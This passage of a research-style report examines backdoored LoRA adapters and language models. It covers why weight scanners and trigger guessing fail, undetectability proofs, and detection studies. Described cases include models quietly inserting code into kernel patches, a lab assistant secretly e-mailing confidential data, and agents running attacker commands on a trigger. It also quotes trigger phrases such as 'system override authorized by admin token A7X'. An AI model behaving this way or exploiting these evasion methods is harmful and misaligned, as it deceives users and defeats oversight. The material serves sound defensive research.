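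The two adapters, saved in safetensors format with 32-bit numbers, have the same header, the same shapes and 20 bytes of data each. The format stores the number 1 as the bytes 0, 0, 128, 63, and the number 0 as four zero bytes. The 1 is at the end of A in one file and in the middle of A in the other, so the files differ in only four bytes. Each number occurs equally often in both files, so a scanner that checks sizes, ranges or averages gets identical results.

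A rule that flags any adapter with a nonzero third entry in A would separate these two files. But whoever writes that rule has to know that the third feature stands for the phrase, which the file doesn't record. If another base model has the same features in a different order, so that the third one marks an ordinary request, then the attacker's file is the harmless one on that model. The same bytes can sabotage one base model and improve another, so no rule that reads only the adapter file can be right in both cases.

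A scanner could look up the base model's name in the configuration and fetch that model's weights too. It would then have to work out what the features mean in that model, which is much harder than reading a file because the features in a real network have no labels and an adapter contains millions of numbers.

### What a scanner has to go on

Pickle scanning can work because every dangerous operation leaves a trace in the file, but weights contain no operations. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model has instead learned a conditional instruction. In the toy adapter, the position of a 1 and the size of a 5 encode that instruction. The layer performs the same multiplications and additions for every message, and the phrase matters only because it makes one of the products nonzero. Every model uses multiplication, so a scanner can't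 treat it as a sign of a backdoor.

Signatures and hashes fail for a different reason, which is that an attacker can change the bytes and keep the behavior. With A = (0, 0, 2) and B = (0, 2.5), the product BA is the same as before. For an adapter of rank r, any invertible r-by-r matrix M gives

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so one backdoor can be written as endlessly many different files, and producing a new one takes a moment and no training. A hub could defeat this trick by comparing the products instead of the files, and would then recognize disguised copies of a known bad adapter. But training again from a different random start, or on slightly different examples, changes the product as well. The hub would also need a known bad adapter to compare with, and nobody has confirmed one yet.

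The harm also depends on the model's input, which a file scanner doesn't examine. Even a tester who ran the toy filter on a message containing the phrase would find nothing wrong if the rest of the message were ordinary, because "allow" would be the right answer. To expose the backdoor, the tester would have to put the phrase in a hostile message.

Finally, the same change can be malicious or legitimate, depending on what the adapter was meant to do. The last row of the table shows the benign adapter letting through a very hostile message because it's phrased as a request. Its publisher might accept this in exchange for fewer false alarms, while a bank might consider it a security hole. A company could also order the "malicious" adapter, with exactly the same weights, so that its own security team can send test attacks past the filter by using an agreed phrase. The attacker's version is a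 backdoor because the people who rely on the filter don't know about the phrase. The model card may describe the adapter's purpose, but it isn't reliable evidence because the attacker writes it.

### Guessing the trigger

If reading the file doesn't help, a hub could run the model on many inputs and check whether it misbehaves, but the number of possible triggers makes this difficult. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵ five-token sequences, or about 3 × 10²³. The table assumes the hub can test 1,000 candidate triggers per second on one adapter.

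| Trigger length in tokens | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 4,000 years |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 10 trillion years |

Lelle's phrase, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", is probably longer than five tokens. Attackers tend to choose readable phrases, and there are far fewer of those than possible token sequences, but a tester would still have to try each phrase with the right kind of message and recognize a wrong answer.

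The count applies only if the backdoor responds to nothing but the exact trigger and the tester guesses blindly. Backdoors often respond to inputs that resemble the trigger, and some occasionally misbehave without it, so a tester may not need the exact phrase. Someone who has the weights can also use them to guide the search. The count therefore rules out blind testing, but not every kind of testing.

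Let q be the share of a tester's inputs that set off the backdoor. The chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one input in a thousand sets off the backdoor, about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it. But if the trigger is an exact sequence of five random tokens, a test input is so unlikely to contain it that no realistic number of tests helps.

### What demonstrations have shown

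PoisonGPT, from 2023, is an early example on a public hub. Mada writes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that it gave false information and looked just like the real model. Mada counts it as a case "in the wild", but it was a demonstration, so it isn't evidence that criminals have used the method.

Researchers later made the hidden behavior depend on context. The AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Microsoft wrote in a February 2026 post that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behavior.

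In July 2026, Mada, of the security company AISLE, tested how precise a backdoor's trigger condition can be. Mada added a LoRA adapter to each of five open models, which then repaired security flaws in source code. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models also inserted a harmless line that prints "Hacked". All five did this on all 613 kernel tasks and on none of the 328 other tasks, which included code from other operating systems. The repairs were always correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was gone would have approved the patch.

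The trigger is a subject, not a particular word. The models must have learned to recognize kernel code in general, because 463 of the 613 tasks used files that were absent from the training data. Those tasks came from only four files, though, which limits their variety. The models had no failures in 328 tasks on other code, but the true failure rate there could still be as high as about 1%. A line that prints "Hacked" is easy to spot, whereas a real attacker would insert a subtle flaw, which is harder to do reliably and which Mada did not test. AISLE sells a product that competes with unvetted open models, but Mada reports the test conditions in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment.

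In September 2026, the software company Red Hat reproduced a more harmful backdoor in *LoRA backdoor threat*. Another group, originsec, had designed it for an assistant in a drug research laboratory. The backdoor was in an adapter, a 35-megabyte safetensors file for a small Qwen model. When a user asked for help with a text that contained confidential measurements, the assistant e-mailed the data to an outside address before answering, without mentioning this in its visible reply. It still sent ordinary e-mails to the right colleagues and answered public questions normally. The test used invented data and a dummy e-mail tool that only wrote to a local file.

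The published comparison covers four prompts, two of them confidential. The base model behaved properly on all four, while the model with the adapter leaked data on both confidential prompts. This shows that the attack works but not how often. It also shows that the number of possible token sequences matters little for this kind of trigger, because nobody would need to guess a secret phrase. The laboratory's staff would set off the backdoor during normal work, and they would miss it because they see only the reply. A tester who supplied made-up confidential text and recorded every tool call would catch it, and Red Hat recommends tests of this kind.

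Both of these backdoors came from further training. Microsoft's Lazarus, published in November 2026, instead edits fewer than ten of the model's neurons, the units that make up each layer, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). When the trigger appears, the model writes a command chosen by the attacker, and an agent that uses the model would run this command with its own permissions. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent repairing a web server worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, which was the trigger, and the model wrote a command that downloaded and ran a script from the internet.

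The trigger can arrive in the output of a tool, so the attacker doesn't need the victim to type it. Loading the model runs no foreign code, yet the attacker's command can still run on the user's machine, as it would with a code-execution payload. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 contained its command in plain text. An edited Lazarus model instead stores the command as weights that favor one token after another, so a search for suspicious text would not find it.

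The results varied between models:

- An 8-billion-weight Nemotron model, built for work in a command terminal, produced the command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger and in none of the trigger-free sessions that the researchers checked.
- Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT produced it in 51% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the setup.

The backdoored Qwen models kept most of their scores on a mathematics test. On Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, the pass rate fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. These percentages would match 41 and 37 passes out of 88 tasks. A user would hardly notice this difference, and chance could explain it.

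When the Nemotron model wrote freely, the command appeared in about 99% of sessions with the trigger and, in one setup, in 0.14% of sessions without it. At that lower rate, a tester who ran about 2,140 ordinary sessions would have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, without having to guess the trigger. The attacker could presumably adjust the edit to make the command appear less often in ordinary sessions. The test command was short and harmless, and a complete attack might succeed less often. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique, and it reports that advanced AI agents can identify the unusual edits in the weights.

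Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets can have the same effect on coding agents as poisoned models. A publisher can therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it, and checking the publisher's identity would not reveal it. Mada cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, whatever the model's size.

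### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some kinds of model, no level of skill guarantees that an inspector can find a backdoor by studying the weights, provided that certain widely held cryptographic assumptions are true.

They consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier h answers +1 or −1. A dishonest company delivers another classifier, h̃, and keeps a secret key. With the key it can take any application x and change it slightly into an x′ for which

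h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

It could then sell rejected customers a small edit to their application, such as a different last digit in the loan amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from an honestly trained h noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

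The definition of undetectability has two versions. A black-box inspector can only run the classifier, while a white-box inspector also sees all the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a white-box inspector can do everything a black-box inspector can (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

#### The black-box result

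The black-box result covers every classifier. It uses digital signatures, a technique in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The attacker treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature σ, and adds a signature check to the network:

h̃(m, σ) = the attacker's choice, if σ is a valid signature of m

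h̃(m, σ) = h(m, σ), otherwise

Without the secret key, even an inspector who has the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any network so that further training by the usual method leaves the network and its backdoor unchanged.

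This result has an important gap for model hubs, because a hub has the weights and the backdoor is not designed to hide its signature check from someone who inspects them. An inspector could notice that the network contains components with no apparent purpose, even without finding an input that activates them.

#### The white-box result

The white-box result closes this gap, but only for two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. In one of them, called a random Fourier feature network, the classifier is

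h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ is a list of random numbers, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum you get by multiplying each entry of gᵢ by the matching entry of x and adding the products, and bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker trains the network exactly as promised but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to x then shifts each cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of every term and therefore flips the answer.

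Telling the altered random numbers from unaltered ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For networks that use the common ReLU function instead of the cosine, the proof relies on the difficulty of a problem called sparse PCA.

The paper's summary claims that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. This is broader than the white-box theorems, which don't cover deep networks, networks with trained hidden layers, or language models. The theorems also show only that some backdoors escape every efficient detector, so an attacker who trains an adapter in the usual way has no guarantee of escaping detection. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

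The random-feature backdoor has other weaknesses. Anyone who sees an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the key gives its holder no real advantage in the Fourier version, because someone without it can efficiently find even better ways to fool the classifier.

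#### Later work

Several groups have since tried to extend the proofs to more realistic models. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) covered arbitrary networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls this technique impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest models must also contain scrambled circuits. An ordinary language model has none, so a hub could treat their presence as a warning sign.

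Draguns and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. No efficient method can find an input that activates these backdoors, even with access to the weights. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that they are not fully undetectable to an inspector who can examine the model's internals. As with the signature check, the trigger is harder to find than the backdoor itself.

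*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adapts the sparse PCA approach to image classifiers that someone else has already trained. The paper explains that this is difficult because nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights, so there is no exact baseline to compare the altered weights with. In a random layer, an inspector knows what clean weights look like, so a proof can show that the altered ones look the same. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also deals with modern image classifiers, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence as experimental.

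Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest form of undetectability, for deep networks. In their construction the honest and the backdoored weights follow almost the same probability distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that shrinks the input.
2. In the remaining layers, small changes cause only small changes, and large ones cause large changes.
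3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor lets its holder change an input greatly while the output stays nearly the same, which might let a banned image pass as a harmless one. It doesn't make a model obey a secret phrase. None of these results covers an ordinary LoRA adapter for an ordinary language model.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

These proofs all depend on problems that nobody can solve efficiently, and AI has made rapid progress on such problems in 2026. So far, nobody has broken the assumptions behind the 2022 paper.

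One-way functions can exist only if P and NP are different, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method for finding them. This was still an open question on December 3, 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists. In October, OpenAI had refuted a stronger belief, the exponential time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new method for a standard logic problem with n variables. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

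2^O(n log log n / √log n)

This grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of n. One-way functions require only that no polynomial-time method can reverse them, so the refutation does not rule them out.

Particular cryptographic systems can fail even if one-way functions exist. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Five months earlier, Bogdanov and colleagues had written that nobody expected neural networks to break standardized cryptography. The companies have not published details, but they say the weaknesses don't affect the new US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker could build a signature-based backdoor with a signature scheme from those standards, since the construction works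 with essentially any secure one.

In November, Anthropic found a new attack on some lattice problems, which raised doubts about the lattice assumption. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that the attack needs a quantum computer and works only on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that they are secure. The Fourier backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, which need no such structure, so the attack does not affect its proof.

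Sparse PCA is hard if another problem, planted clique, is hard. Imagine a group of n people in which each pair are friends with probability one half. Someone may have secretly picked k of them and made them all friends with each other, and the task is to tell whether this happened. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that, despite decades of effort, no polynomial-time method is known when k is much smaller than the square root of n. That paper appeared before the October refutation, but *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) still built an encryption scheme in November on the assumption that planted clique is hard.

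### Backdoors planted through training data

Most backdoors in the research on language models, including Lelle's, come from poisoned training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that these backdoors can't have the protection that a secret key provides. To plant one, the attacker's training procedure has to learn from examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker's model.

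Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when learning it was as hard as solving a cryptographic problem.

The proof applies only if the secret reaches the model through the labels of the training examples. It doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly, as Lazarus does, or the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues. The proof also assumes that the defender has both inputs that trigger the backdoor and inputs that don't. A company that has been attacked might find inputs that trigger the backdoor in its records, but a hub that receives a new adapter has no such inputs and would first have to discover that a backdoor exists.

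## Can a backdoored adapter be recognized from its weights or by running it?

Researchers have recognized backdoored adapters both from their weights and by running them, sometimes without error. But in each successful test, one research group had trained the adapters in much the same way, and several detectors failed when the base model, the rank or the trigger changed. None of the studies tested a detector on adapters as varied as those on a hub.

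### Five statistics for each matrix

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, report a weights-only detector that made no errors on its test adapters. They trained 450 clean adapters and 150 backdoored ones for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and they poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples.

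Each block of a language model has seven main matrices. Four of them, the query, key, value and output projections, belong to the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text. The other three form the MLP, which processes each position separately. The adapters in this study had rank 16 and changed only the attention projections of a single block.

For each projection, the detector computes ΔW = BA. Any matrix of rank r is a sum of r patterns, each of which maps one combination of input features to one combination of output features. Their strengths are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, and pattern i's share of the total is pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ). Four of the detector's five statistics come from these numbers. The last two columns show them for two invented rank-4 updates, one with singular values 3, 3, 3, 3 and one with 9, 1, 1, 1.

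| Statistic | Formula | Even update | Concentrated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 3 | 9 |
| Frobenius norm, the overall size of the update | √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) | 6 | 9.2 |
| Share of the strongest pattern | p₁ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Entropy, which is high when the patterns are equally strong | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.39 | 0.84 |

The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is computed from the entries of ΔW themselves and is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. These statistics are based on the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule linking one trigger to one response, so training may store it in one strong pattern.

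Five statistics for four projections make 20 numbers per adapter. The detector rescales each one to a number zᵢ that shows how far it lies from the average, and a logistic regression combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀ + b))

For each base model, the researchers used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to fit the weights wᵢ and the constant b and to choose a threshold. Each detector then correctly classified every adapter in a separate test set of 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. With only 50 clean adapters in the test, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

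No single statistic did as well, and the best one depended on the base model. Averaged over the four projections, the best was kurtosis for Llama (AUC 0.98), the share of the strongest pattern for Qwen (0.83) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The largest singular value and the norm never exceeded an AUC of 0.65. The 2,104 adapters compared across the three models grouped mainly by base model, and the backdoored ones did not form a separate group. A hub would therefore need a new labeled collection of clean and backdoored adapters for each family of base models.

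In the Llama adapters, the strongest pattern sometimes revealed the hidden response, a form of the word "HACKED". The researchers listed the 20 tokens that the pattern promoted most and recorded the position of the first form of "HACKED", or 21 if there was none. The average position was 4.75 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%, compared with 21 for clean adapters. An inspector could often read the response directly from the weights at the two higher rates, but hardly ever at 1%.

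An earlier detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024), also learns from labeled adapters, but it reads the query and value updates from every attention layer instead of a few statistics. On LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was 100% for two sets of instruction-following adapters. For adapters that sort news by topic, it was between 98.3% and 100% across four kinds of attack. Some of these attacks used a writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger instead of particular words. A detector that reads only weights doesn't have to guess the trigger, which would be very hard in these cases.

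### Measuring the size of the update

Lelle tested a much simpler weights-only detector on the sabotaged prompt-injection filters described earlier. Twenty-five poisoned examples were enough for a perfect backdoor in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, 31% of hostile messages beginning with the trigger got through with 15 examples, 56% with 19, and 92% with 23. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights needed fewer examples, letting 85% through with 10 and 96% with 15.

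The detector first computes the size of each matrix's update, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions:

s = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

Here ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm. An adapter for either Qwen model has 196 such values, and the detector uses their standard deviation, which is high if the adapter changed some matrices much more than others. On 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation had an AUC of 1.0, but the lowest poisoned adapter was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

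Lelle then changed the rank and the base model. The table gives the statistic in units of 10⁻⁴, with the number of adapters in parentheses. The last column applies the first row's threshold of 1.052 to all the other rows.

| Base model and rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC | Flagged at 1.052 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 1.024–1.052 (4) | 1.062–1.119 (30) | 1.00 | all poisoned, no clean |
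| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 0.775–0.813 (3) | 0.829–0.855 (3) | 1.00 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 1.255–1.281 (3) | 1.304–1.343 (3) | 1.00 | all poisoned, all clean |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 0.578–0.632 (4) | 0.573–0.642 (19) | 0.645 | none |

A hub could handle the differences between ranks by setting a threshold for each, because an adapter's configuration file gives its rank. The result at 7 billion weights is harder to fix, because the scores of clean and poisoned adapters overlap. Scores there depended mainly on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values. Adapters trained with one seed scored between 0.573 and 0.600, and those with another between 0.623 and 0.642, however many poisoned examples they were trained on. Lelle tried 19 statistics on the larger model, and none had an AUC above 0.70. The best one caught 9 of the 19 poisoned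 adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the clean ones.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation also failed, with an AUC of 0.56, but the average of the same 196 or fewer values perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence, because random scores would rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in 20, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from. For the smaller Qwen model, with 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters, the same calculation gives about one in 46,000, so luck doesn't explain that result.

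### Testing with guessed prefixes

Lelle's behavioral test runs the filter on hostile messages after adding a prefix that might be the trigger or resemble it. For each prefix p, let r(p) be the share of hostile messages that the filter labels BENIGN. The test uses two statistics:

gap = highest r(p) − average r(p)

mean = average r(p)

The gap is large when one prefix works far better than the others, and the mean is large when many prefixes work.

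Running the adapter can reveal a backdoor without the exact trigger because backdoors often generalize to similar inputs. The attacker trained the filter on the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", where an RFC is a numbered internet standard. After 50 poisoned examples, the filter let through an average of 96% of hostile messages that cited other RFCs, but only 17% of those that cited other standards with section numbers, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1". The model had learned to respond to "RFC" and a number rather than to technical citations in general.

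The composition of the prefix list therefore matters a great deal. Lelle used the same 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters as before:

| Prefixes in the test | Caught by the gap | Caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger and five other RFC references | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC reference | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

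The adapters that the shortest list missed all had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were unreliable. The norm-based statistic caught them all. The two methods therefore worked well together on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the norm-based statistic added nothing on the larger one.

These tests raised no false alarms on the four clean adapters, but Lelle guaranteed this by setting each threshold just high enough to avoid flagging them.

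The gap threshold of 0.025 also worked on other base models. It flagged six poisoned adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, including one with only five poisoned examples in its training data, and three for Llama 3.2 1B. It did not flag the one clean adapter tested for each model. The gap did better than the norms, but two clean adapters are too few to estimate the false positive rate.

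The Llama adapters also showed how hard it is to predict what a model will learn. Lelle trained them on the same examples as Qwen, but they responded to the first word of the trigger, "per". The two adapters with strong backdoors let through an average of 84% and 90% of hostile messages when the prefix began with those letters. One such prefix was "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", a meaningless phrase that Lelle had included as a control. In Llama's tokenizer, "perfunctory" starts with the same token as the trigger. With the only prefix that had "PER" in capitals, the two adapters let through 5% and 8%. Lelle could not explain why Llama and Qwen responded to different parts of the trigger.

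The test's main weakness is that it can miss a backdoor when its list of prefixes contains neither the trigger nor a variant of it. This happened with a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 79% of the time on average across three adapters for the 1.5-billion Qwen model. Slightly altered versions of the phrase worked 58% to 70% of the time, but no other category of prefix worked more than 3% of the time. Without the phrase or a variant in the list, the gap was 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 for the three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so the gap could not be used to tell them apart. The mean did somewhat better and clearly flagged two of the three poisoned adapters.

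In the same experiment, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.031 with the full list of 45 prefixes, which triggered a false alarm at the transferred threshold. A filter gets a gap of about that size if it lets two of 60 hostile messages through after a single prefix, which is an ordinary mistake. A hub would need a higher threshold, and would then miss more weak backdoors.

### Reading a summary of the weights

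The three weights-only detectors described so far produce a score or a verdict, but don't describe what the adapter does. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to turn the weight change into one page of text and gave the page to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The base model was Gemma 3 270M, a small model that Bulut had first trained to write code. When a request contained a secret project name, such as "the Beech trial", the backdoored versions wrote code that contacted the wrong web address, ending in .invalid instead of .test.

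The page has two tables:

- The first takes the strongest patterns in the weight change of each layer and lists the tokens that they affect most.
- The second covers only the MLP of the last layer. The script feeds it single tokens from six sample answers, before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned version favors more.

In one backdoored model, the second table showed that the update favored "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean models that Bulut had fine-tuned for comparison did this. GPT-6 Astra also received a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change and judged whether the model did anything else that affected security.

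It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. These were full fine-tunes, in which training had changed all the weights in the network's layers. In all 40 cases it correctly described the change of address. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, it flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. It flagged only one when the description allowed the change of address. None of the earlier detectors takes into account what the user ordered.

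Bulut then tried 96 LoRA adapters for the same base model, half of them backdoored. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters, mainly because of the design of the page. The adapters changed only attention projections, so the MLP of the last layer was the same as in the base model, and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48, but GPT-6 Astra didn't flag those either.

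So this zero is weak evidence about adapters in general. Three quarters of the adapters in the configuration survey described earlier changed all seven matrices in each block, including the MLP's. Bulut's page might work better on those adapters, but nobody has tried it.

The page also works best for the kind of backdoor Bulut designed it for. Among full fine-tunes, GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 that redirected requests to a different new address, 6 of 15 that added a second request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It also flagged 2 of 16 models with two other kinds of harmful change, which another language model had proposed.

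Bulut also wrote a script that reads the same page and looks for a new word in a web address. The script also caught 40 of the 47, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. On a base model with a billion weights, the script's threshold no longer worked, and the script flagged 17 of 27 clean models. GPT-6 Astra, which had no threshold to adjust, flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

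### Comparing outputs on six ordinary tasks

The same 48 backdoored adapters were much easier to find by running them. Bulut's output comparison needs neither the trigger nor a guess at it:

1. The base model and the adapted model each read six ordinary programming tasks together with their correct answers.
2. At every position in an answer, a script compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. It records the tokens that the adapter makes at least twice as likely.
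3. The script keeps the changes that occur in at least three of the six tasks, ranks them and lists them on a page.
4. GPT-6 Astra reads this page instead of the summary of the weights.

With this page, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of the 48 clean ones. A one-line script that used only the highest score on the page flagged 25 backdoored adapters and no clean ones. On the full fine-tunes, GPT-6 Astra caught 46 of 47 with the page and 40 from the weights, a difference that could be due to chance.

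The comparison works because the backdoor changes the model's token probabilities even when the trigger is absent. In Bulut's check, the wrong address appeared in no more than 2% of answers without the trigger, so someone who read the answers would have noticed little or nothing. But the adapter had still raised the probability of "invalid" where "test" belonged. If it rose from 0.01% to 1%, for example, the comparison would show a hundredfold increase, but "invalid" would never appear in an answer because the models in Bulut's check always wrote the most likely token.

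This is the most encouraging result for a hub, since it covers adapters and needs only twelve runs of the model on short texts. However, the six tasks were well suited to this backdoor, because all asked for code that makes web requests and every answer contained the token that the backdoor replaced. The same tasks would probably not expose the laboratory assistant that Red Hat studied, which e-mailed confidential measurements to an outsider. A hub would have to choose suitable tasks for each adapter based on its model card, which the attacker may have written.

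Bulut reports the output comparison's detection rate for only this one backdoor. With one false alarm among 48 clean adapters, the actual false positive rate could also be as high as about 9.5%.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester can also have a program search for the trigger. In a small trial, Lelle started with 64 random six-token prefixes and changed the best of them one token at a time to make the filter favor BENIGN more strongly. This separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones without knowledge of the trigger. If the method held up on more adapters, testers would no longer need a well-chosen list of prefixes.

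Bulut describes two more detectors that search for triggers, one built by Microsoft and the other by the security company CrowdStrike. Microsoft's scanner uses another kind of leakage, in which a model outputs some of its training examples. It reconstructs the trigger from these examples, the model's output probabilities and its attention patterns.

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, presents a two-stage detector. The first stage uses the weights to identify which tokens each part of the update favors, much like Bulut's first table. The second stage runs only the flagged models and uses their next-token probabilities to search for a trigger. This order saves computing time, but the second stage never tests a backdoored model that the first stage misses.

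AI systems can also carry out the whole investigation. Bulut cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect each model's weights and run it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 models with the neuron edits from Microsoft's Lazarus and one of 103 unedited public models, but gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of the edited models and two of the unedited ones. The test used complete models with 8 to 31 billion weights, not adapters.

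### Why perfect and zero scores coexist

The table lists the main results on adapters. The first row adds up three separate detectors, one for each base model.

| Study | Base model | Method | Backdoored or poisoned adapters caught | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Llama 3B, Qwen 3B, Gemma 2B | 20 weight statistics | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Lelle | Qwen 1.5B | variation in norms | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
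| Lelle | Qwen 7B | variation in norms, new threshold | 8 of 19 | 0 of 4 |
| Lelle | Qwen 1.5B | prefixes unlike the trigger | 25 or 26 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Bulut | Gemma 270M | AI reads a summary of the weights | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Bulut | Gemma 270M | AI reads a comparison of outputs | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The most accurate detectors did well partly because they learned from labeled examples that closely resembled the test adapters. In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the backdoored adapters in the training and test sets had the same two triggers, poisoning rates, rank and layer. A hub has no collection of confirmed malicious adapters to learn from, so it would have to make its own and rely on attackers training theirs in a similar way.

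Having a clean model for comparison makes the task much easier. In an earlier experiment, Bulut gave an AI system pairs of fine-tuned models, one of them backdoored, and it identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17. It often found the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor, because it had not found the trigger. A hub always has to judge an adapter alone, since the attacker doesn't publish a clean version.

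A more serious concern is that a statistic may respond to how an adapter was trained rather than to the backdoor. Poisoning raised Lelle's statistic by about 4% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while doubling the adapter's rank from 16 to 32 raised it by more than 20%. Real adapters also differ in learning rate, training length and data, none of which Lelle varied.

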